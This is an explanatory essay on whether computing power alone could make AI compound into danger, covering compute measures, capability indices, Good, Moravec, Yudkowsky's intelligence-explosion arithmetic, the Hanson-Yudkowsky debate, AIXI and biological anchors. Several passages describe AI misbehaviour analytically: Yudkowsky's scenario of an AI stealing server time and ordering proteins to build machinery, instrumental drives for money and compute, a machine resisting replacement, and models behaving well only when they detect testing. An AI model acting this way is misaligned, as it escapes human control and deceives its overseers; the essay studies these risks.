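# Is Computing Power Enough? Compute, Compounding Intelligence and Dangerous AI

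## What is compute, and what is being claimed about it?

Compute is the amount of calculation that an artificial intelligence (AI) system uses or has available. Companies get it by buying or renting specialised chips. They use it to create AI models, test ideas for better ones and run the finished models for customers. Many people think compute mainly determines how intelligent an AI is. Heffernan's market commentary, *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, gives a common version of this view, which is that the main limit on AI is now computing power and the energy behind it, rather than ideas or data. A stronger version holds that an AI with more computing power becomes more intelligent, uses that intelligence to get still more computing power, and so grows without limit until it is dangerous.

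### How a model is trained and run

Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models. A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out random. In pretraining, a computer runs the model on passages of text to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). It compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well.

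A second stage, reinforcement learning, sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.)

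Running a trained model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one token at a time, with a new round of calculation for each token. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers therefore uses more compute than one that answers at once. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop, with tools such as a web browser, so that it can carry out a task in many steps.

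All of this is arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, and inference takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.

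The other unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. The two convert into each other:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use it to estimate the cost of training runs. They assume a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, pretraining utilisation of 15–35%, and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. With these values and 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs between $170 million and $340 million. 100,000 such chips would finish it in about 47 days.

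### Training, experiments and inference

Training compute is the calculation used to create a model. The term usually covers only the final run that produces the released model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many leading models use much less. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOP, according to figures from Kaplan in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report.

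Researchers use experimental compute to find out which ideas work before they commit to a final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, and generating artificial training text. The final-run share was also small at two Chinese companies, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These figures are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual FLOP, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

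Inference compute runs the finished model. It sets how many copies can work at once and how long each can spend on a problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips at the end of 2025. Roughly half of the company's compute that year went to inference, for around a billion users. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's upper bound on the number of AI agents that could soon exist is nearly 2 billion, assuming they run on cheap models.

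These uses overlap. Reinforcement learning counts as training, but much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts to be scored. When a company uses copies of its own model for AI research, that inference is an input to the next model. The chips are largely interchangeable between uses, and a company does not have to own the ones it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

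### Capability and how to measure it

Capability means what a model can do. In the popular argument, "intelligence" usually means the same thing, but nobody can measure machine intelligence directly, so researchers use test results. Two measures have become common.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, of different ages into one scale. Any single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all fail it and later models all pass. Epoch AI links older benchmarks to newer ones by using models that have taken several of them to estimate their relative difficulty. A model scores higher if it does better on the harder benchmarks. The score has no meaning in itself, but a curve fitted for each benchmark converts it into the result that a model with that score should get. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that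 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a five-point gap represents about four months of progress.

METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR first pays experts to do the tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results,

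p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the values: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

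A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that an agent can do half of everything a person might do in 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. Since May 2026 METR has also warned that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The ECI is therefore the better guide for the newest models.

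### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Two models can reach the same capability with very different amounts of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a method's algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute it needs to reach a given level of capability, so halving that compute doubles the efficiency.

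A graph makes the idea clearer. Put training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical, and a given method traces a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, because each level of capability now costs less. Epoch AI calls the size of that move the compute efficiency gain, and uses it to define effective compute:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

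Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a quarter. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then gives the capability that used to take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that larger figure is its effective compute. Better data can have the same effect. If researchers filter the junk out of a training set and the model reaches its old score with half the calculation, measured efficiency rises just as it would with a better algorithm, so "algorithmic" efficiency as people usually measure it includes data. The formula also holds only if a method saves the same proportion at every scale. Some methods help large runs more than small ones (scale-dependent improvements), so no single number describes their gain.

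The claim that "compute drives capability" could turn out to be wrong if "compute" means physical compute, which is chips and the hours they run. If it means effective compute, the claim is close to true by definition, because effective compute already includes every improvement in algorithms and data. The popular view that more machines produce more intelligence is about physical compute.

### Three claims in one

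The argument that an AI with enough computing power will grow without limit and become dangerous combines three claims. Any of them could be true while another is false.

The scaling claim is that more compute makes AI more capable. To test this cleanly, researchers hold the method and data fixed and change only the amount of compute. They have done this often enough to find regular patterns, called scaling laws. The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. The gain from each doubling of compute might be small, constant or growing. Only growing gains would fit the idea that an AI's intelligence grows faster the more computing power it has.

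The compounding claim is that more capability brings in more compute or better software, which then increase capability further. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop can run in two ways. A more capable AI can help researchers find more efficient methods, which produce a more capable AI. Or the AI's work can earn money that pays for more chips. A company might sell the AI's services and reinvest the income, as happens now, or an AI might earn the money and rent servers itself. These situations are very different, though the arithmetic of growth could be the same in both.

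Most technologies feed back into their own development to some degree, as when computers help engineers design computers, so we can conclude little from the existence of a loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use "self-sustaining acceleration" only for the case in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They use "intelligence explosion" only for a more extreme case, in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time. The phrase goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would cause an intelligence explosion. A company can hand all of its AI research to AI and still see progress slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

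The sufficiency claim is that this process is enough, by itself, to make a system dangerous. This means that no separate breakthrough in design is necessary, no particular data, no particular goal in the system and no human being with bad intentions. If any of these were also necessary, the claim would be false, even if compute were indispensable. The claim does not depend on compounding, because if the scaling claim holds strongly enough, people could build a dangerous system by buying chips in the ordinary way, with no loop.

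### Able to do harm, or disposed to do it

A dangerously capable system is one that could cause large-scale harm if it, or someone using it, tried to. This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone will try, or on the system's disposition, which is what it tends to do when it has the choice.

An experiment by Epoch AI illustrates the difference between a model's ability to do harm and its intention to do it. Researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, the task of attacking the Firefox browser in an offline test environment. It worked from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human help. It built webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. This is a serious ability, since Firefox has over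 200 million users. But the researchers chose the target, and the result gives no reason to think that GLM 5.3 would attack a browser unasked. The model would not need any intention of its own to do harm if a criminal directed it.

Developers measure capability and disposition separately. IT之家 reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which has a record capability score of 174, scored 2.67 on Anthropic's automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Disposition is harder to test because a model can behave well when it recognises that it is being tested, whereas it cannot solve a problem beyond its ability. Kaplan warns that models' growing awareness of being evaluated makes such scores harder to interpret.

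The claim that compute is enough for dangerous AI can mean two things. On the weaker reading, compute is enough to make a system able to do great harm, but actual harm also requires a person who uses it to do harm or some motive in the system. The stronger reading is that compute supplies the motive too. Its supporters must explain why a more capable system would start to want things that put people at risk. They usually point to instrumental goals, such as getting money or more compute, which help with almost any other aim.

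## Why would more computing power make intelligence compound?

I. J. Good made the compounding claim twice in the 1960s, when computers could play draughts and prove simple theorems. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He argued that a machine with the intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but that a baby Newton would then cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. People could educate this machine, teach it its own workings, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected science to advance explosively from that point.

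A larger machine needs more hardware and a more economical one needs a better design, so the request involves both. Good also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, setting off an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

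Compute matters mainly at the start of this argument. Good thought that computers would probably run about a million times faster than the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would still need to do a huge number of calculations in parallel. He also wrote that designing it would take a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and the design work is the part that repeats in each round. The argument doesn't guarantee that each round brings as much improvement as the last. If every gain were half the size of the one before, all the later gains together would only equal the first.

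### Moravec and raw power

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave compute a much larger role. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared the human visual system with his laboratory's computer, a PDP-10. He estimated that the visual system applies a simple operation, such as finding edges, to a million-point image 10,000 times a second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do this once, making it 1.6 million times slower.

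Moravec thought this gap explained why AI had progressed slowly. Researchers without enough computing power had to look for clever shortcuts that might not exist. With more power, they could try crude methods, compare them by experiment and use the results to improve their tools, which would speed up the next round. He compared this with early flight, where builders with strong engines could get a poor aeroplane off the ground and then refine it.

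A sceptical reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives in the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. It expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and suggests that existing computers might achieve it with good enough programs. It also proposes a way to test whether brute force could solve vision. A slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, given enough time, and on Moravec's figures the PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or under two days. If brute force were enough, someone should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. The reply still accepts that the shortest path to AI may well include Moravec's million-fold increase in processing power.

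Two decades later, *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) opened with the claim that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) supports this with evidence that the power available to a typical AI program stayed near one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990. It then rose to 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. Because the brain is about 100,000 times larger, he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, and he expected home computers to have that much before 2030.

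In a comment published with the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had chosen fields such as chess and image analysis, where everyone agreed that processing power was the limit. Many researchers avoided those fields and worked on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Moravec answered that intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge.

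Both men were partly right. The hardware forecast has held up well. One hundred million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and the chip in Denain and Wu's cost estimates peaks at nearly ten times that rate, although an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same unit. But the chip has no abilities until someone loads a trained model onto it, and the model's knowledge comes from its training text.

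### Overhang, speed and design

In Moravec's account, hardware improves mostly through the work of the computer industry. For an AI to advance rapidly through its own efforts, something has to change faster than the industry does. Writers on AI risk usually describe three ways this could happen.

One is a hardware overhang, in which far more computing power exists than a newly invented AI needs. Suppose the first AI able to do a researcher's job ran on 100 H100 chips. A company with OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, could run 17,000 copies as soon as it had one. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that slow progress in software makes a sudden jump more likely, because more cheap hardware piles up before people find the right software. But an overhang multiplies the number of AIs only once, until the chips run out, so it isn't a feedback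 loop. The new AI would also have to displace the chips' current users.

A speed explosion could happen if the researchers who improve computers were themselves programs running on those computers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has worked through the arithmetic. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from human engineers who double the speed of computers every 18 months. Researchers who run on the new computers think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next one takes them 9 months, and the one after that 4.5:

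18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

After 36 months the speed would be infinite. In continuous form, let y be the amount of time the researchers have experienced and let computer speed be eʸ. Their time passes at the speed of their computers, so

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and y goes to infinity when ordinary time t reaches the constant C.

Physics rules out infinite speed, and Yudkowsky does not offer this as a forecast. His earlier blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) applies the same equation to a period of stagnation. If chip technology hit a problem that took ten years of research to solve, researchers running 64 times faster would solve it in about eight weeks. This result depends on factories, instruments and robots speeding up as much as the researchers do. Otherwise, the researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

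The remaining route is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, in which an AI finds better ways of thinking and uses them to find even better ones. Yudkowsky considers this the most powerful of the three. He ranks the ways of using a given amount of computing power as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". In this ranking, adding more minds helps least because many problems have steps that must be done in order. Designing better minds helps most because no number of chimpanzees can do a human scientist's work. He admits that little solid data supports the ranking.

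### Three values of k

All of these routes put the products of thinking back into thinking, and Yudkowsky calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show why the size of the yield matters. Each neutron in the reactor could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces.

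For an AI, k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. One initial unit then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, the total levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − k), which is 2 units for k = 0.5 and 10 units for k = 0.9. If k is above 1, the total grows without limit. At k = 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds more than 100 units.

The length of a round matters too. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its reaction took two minutes to double only because some of the neutrons came out late. If all the neutrons had come out at once, the same k would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. For an AI, building a chip factory is a slow round and rewriting code is a fast one. In Yudkowsky's example, an investment that grows 100-fold in a year is far worse than one that grows by a factor of 1.001 every hour, which compounds to more than 6,000-fold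 over a year.

Yudkowsky describes three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself gains only log(w). It can add that gain to its work and try again, which gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. Take w = 1,000 and logarithms to base 10:

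| Round | Work invested | Result | Gain over previous round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,003 | 3.0013009 | 0.0013009 |
| 3 | 1,003.0013009 | 3.0013015 | 0.0000006 |

Each gain is about 2,300 times smaller than the one before, so k is about 0.0004 and the process is over after one round.

The sum converges this fast because the AI has one fixed amount of work to invest. An AI that kept working would keep improving, although more and more slowly. The units of performance matter even more. If each extra unit let the AI do ten times as much useful work, the logarithm would cancel out and k would be 1. So test scores that rise with the logarithm of compute don't by themselves show that the loop fizzles, because that depends on how much more useful research an AI with higher scores can do.

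In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, where people reinvest their discoveries and output grows exponentially. AI would contribute a little at first and more later, and growth would speed up gradually. The "intelligence explosion" has a k well above 1 and short rounds. Human beings have never been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons with the proceeds of their inventions, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could do so would grow much faster than any human economy. (Later economists have replaced k with equations that can be fitted to data.)

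Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle is human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But evolution changed the brain's design as well as its size, so, as Yudkowsky says, we can learn little from this record about what more hardware does for a fixed design.

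Chess separates the effects of computing power and better programs more clearly. With a constant program, exponentially more computing power brings only a linear rise in playing strength, which is the fizzle pattern. Better programs raised playing strength much more. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 on an ordinary processor with a fifth of the FLOP/s. The real difference in computing power was larger, because that figure leaves out Deep Blue's special chess chips, whose work Moravec rated as equal to 3 million MIPS.

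### How the AI gets more hardware

In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, an AI first improves quickly without waiting for new chip factories, such as by rewriting its own code or by buying or stealing time on far more servers. When these easy gains run out, it is smart enough to predict how proteins fold. It then emails laboratories to order custom proteins and uses them to build molecular machinery, and then far faster computers.

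Existing servers matter because an AI can get access to them quickly, either permanently or through a short rental. They also make better software more valuable. An innovation that costs $1 million and makes everything 1% more efficient is worth buying for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one. Similarly, an improved algorithm produces a larger gain when there are more chips to run it on.

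Part of the scenario looks less plausible now, because DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 and no takeoff followed. Yudkowsky had treated this ability as a threshold on the way to great power, but it did not require general intelligence. The scenario also assumes that the AI is trying to improve as fast as it can. Yudkowsky sets aside the possibility that it isn't, so that he can ask how fast growth could be.

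### One machine or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the argument the two men had on their blogs in 2008. Hanson accepted that AI could make growth far faster but doubted that a single machine would do it. He opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to make better tools, and keeps them all to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

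The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that improving tools takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If this is true of AI, a machine with a warehouse of chips would still lack most of the insights it needs to improve, and would have to trade with everyone else to get them.

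Hanson's own model of the future also depends on computing power. Companies run copies of human brains as software, so they can add workers by buying hardware. He estimated that the world economy might then double in somewhere between a month and a year. That growth would be extraordinarily fast, but it would be spread across the whole economy.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test, because better tools made Engelbart's team only slightly faster at making tools. In his account, whether one project could get far ahead of the others depends on whether its discoveries spread. China grew faster than Australia because it could easily import knowledge from other countries. Chimpanzees never caught up with humans because human genes did not pass to them. If an AI's improvements made sense only inside its own code, other projects would likewise be unable to use them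 to catch up.

So far AI has looked more like Hanson's picture. Claude Fable 5.2's record put it only about four months ahead of its nearest rival. This doesn't settle the argument, since Yudkowsky's prediction is about an AI that can already improve itself without much help.

### Would faster computers have helped Intel?

Engineers already use computers to design faster ones, which seems to be the kind of loop people usually have in mind, but Yudkowsky argued that it is very weak. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had been limited to computers from 1998, the next doubling would have taken something like 19 months instead of 18. With computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers couldn't copy the design, it might have taken 17. He thought computing power was not what limited their research, and that Intel probably spent little on it compared with salaries and factories.

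He compared engineers who get more computing power to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays him $500 a year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would keep growing by 4% a year.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was a guess. When a reader objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, he answered that Intel would link many old machines together. Hanson complained that the contrasting model, in which the engineers themselves run on the chips, left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth usually include.

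More compute would probably help today's AI companies more than it would have helped the Intel that Yudkowsky imagined, because compute is one of their largest research costs and AI models running on the same chips now do some of the research. But the companies would still have to use the extra compute to find better methods.

### Premises about compute and premises about design

Each of these arguments needs something to be true of compute and something else to be true of design.

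| Argument | Premise about compute | Premise about design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good's explosion | There is enough hardware for the first ultraintelligent machine | Each machine can design a clearly better one |
| Moravec's raw power | Too little processing power is the main obstacle | Crude methods will work well enough to improve on |
| Hardware overhang | Many more chips exist than the first AI needs | Someone has found the software, and its copies can work together |
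| Speed explosion | Faster chips make researchers faster | AI can do the whole of chip research |
| Yudkowsky's explosion | The AI can get existing servers quickly | Better algorithms keep bringing large gains |

Yudkowsky mentions in passing that more computing power alone might make intelligence compound. A nuclear pile goes critical when someone adds enough identical uranium bricks. Similarly, an AI whose k is just below 1 might pass 1 if a careless group ran it on 100,000 times more hardware, with no new ideas. He saw almost no way to estimate how likely this is. The extra hardware would not be enough unless the AI's design was already capable of significant self-improvement, just as a pile of ordinary bricks will not go critical at any size.

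## Could unlimited computing power replace good design?

With enough computing power, a crude program can solve any problem that has a finite number of possible answers and a rule for recognising a good one. The program tries every answer and keeps the best. Computer scientists call this exhaustive search.

### Searching a whole game

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough for a program to play out every possible game. Players can fill the nine squares in 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 different orders, but many games end early with a win, so there are only 255,168 possible games. The program scores each finished game +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw, and then works backwards. On X's turn, a position is worth the highest score among the positions X can move to, and on O's turn, it is worth the lowest score among the positions O can move to. The empty board is worth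 0, which proves that neither player can force a win.

This program needs no advice about play, such as taking the centre square first, and a laptop can run it in seconds. Given the rules of chess and enough time, the same method would play chess perfectly, but chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Even if OpenAI's 2025 stock of chips (about 1.7 million H100s) could process one position per operation, getting through them all would take about 9 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 600,000 times the age of the universe. Practical chess programs search a small part of the game and estimate the value of positions they haven't played out, and making good estimates takes design.

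Exhaustive search also requires someone to specify the rules and what counts as winning. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to state exactly.

### AIXI

Hutter proposed an ideal agent called AIXI to state the general problem. AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. AIXI tries to collect the largest total reward by the final cycle, m.

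AIXI doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing an action in one line, which in slightly shortened form is:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every program that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards under consideration. A program's weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The bracket adds up the future rewards. The alternating max and Σ signs look ahead through the remaining cycles, as in noughts and crosses. Each max picks the best action, and each Σ averages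 over what the environment might do next. "Arg max" means AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose the observations so far are 0, 1, 0, 1. A program that repeats "01" forever fits them, and so does one that prints "0101" and then only ones. The second program is longer, so AIXI puts more weight on the next observation being 0. If the next observation is 1, AIXI permanently rules out the first program.

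Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible with no built-in bias about its environment. He also proved that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI includes no special methods for vision, language or logic, and would have to learn these for itself. In theory, then, a vast amount of calculation could replace almost everything AI researchers design.

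But no computer can evaluate the formula. The last sum covers all programs, and some of them run forever without producing their next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. His proof applies to computers of any speed, so faster chips don't help. A computer can approximate the answer by running more programs for longer, and will eventually settle on the right action. Hutter notes that this happens extremely slowly and that nobody could ever be sure it had happened.

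### What the bounded version costs

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, searches only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. These programs are candidate agents, whereas those in AIXI's formula are candidate environments. Each candidate agent outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. There are about 2^l programs to run, so the time per cycle is of order t·2^l.

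A program could win this contest by overstating its estimates, so AIXItl admits only programs whose estimates it has proved are never too high. It also finds these proofs by exhaustive search, checking every string of a chosen length P, which takes on the order of P²·2^P steps before the agent does anything. Because proofs are usually much longer than the programs they describe, this search takes even longer than the cycles that follow.

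If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, each program can be about as long as one long sentence of English, and there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, programs to run. Even if each program took only one step, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100s would need about 6 × 10²⁷⁹ seconds to choose a single action. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were an H100, it would still take about 10²⁰⁶ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Buying more chips hardly helps, because each extra bit doubles the work. A million times more computing power would extend the search only from programs of 1,000 bits to programs of 1,020.

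Researchers have built a practical approximation of AIXI. Hutter reports that it learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It avoids the full search by combining a prediction method from data compression with a search method that had worked well in computer Go. Good design thus reduced the computation to an amount a real computer could handle.

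### The price of repeating evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so the computation it took gives another estimate of how much computing power brute force requires. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used it as one of six ways to estimate the training compute for transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

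The estimate, known as the evolution anchor, tries to count all the calculation that animal brains have done. Cotra put the first nervous systems about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time:

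10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is about 200 trillion times the largest known training run. OpenAI's 2025 chips, running at peak speed, would take nearly 2 trillion years to do it. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a 10% weight in her forecast. She put more weight on estimates based on the human brain and existing neural networks, with medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

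Shulman and Bostrom had already tried a similar calculation in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Assuming 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years, they calculated that a computer would need to run at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to simulate them all in one year, depending on how detailed the neuron model was. That is a total of about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, so Cotra's figure falls towards the lower end.

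Cotra's figure could be too low because simulating evolution also requires simulating the world that the brains respond to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, estimates that a world like the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is negligible beside the 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the brains. A realistic planet might take far more than the brains do. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution had a realistic world "for free", but they think a simpler environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably be more efficient for evolving intelligence.

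Evolution may also have produced human intelligence by luck. Any civilisation that looks into its own history will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, this would be true even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Human existence therefore doesn't show that rerunning evolution for the same length of time would produce intelligence again.

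On the other hand, evolution was not a search for intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid a lot of this waste, but they can't tell whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The computation needed therefore depends almost entirely on how well someone designs the search. Reducing Cotra's figure by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶ FLOP, which is still far out of reach. Reducing it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about ten seconds.

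AI companies have not had to repeat evolution. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a million billion times less than the evolution anchor. The models learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, so they started with many of the results of evolution's search. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, finds that the report's overall forecast of human-level AI around the 2050s now looks too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she had assumed.

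### Why data and a goal are separate inputs

Even AIXI, with infinite computing power, needs a stream of observations and a reward from outside. Hutter describes it as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world. A robot running AIXI would need a teacher at first, or its battery would run out before it learned to recharge.

Two of Hutter's examples show why more calculation can't fill this gap. In one, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. There are two possible worlds, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. Before acting, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in, and thinking longer can't provide any. Whichever action it chooses leads to hell in one of the two worlds.

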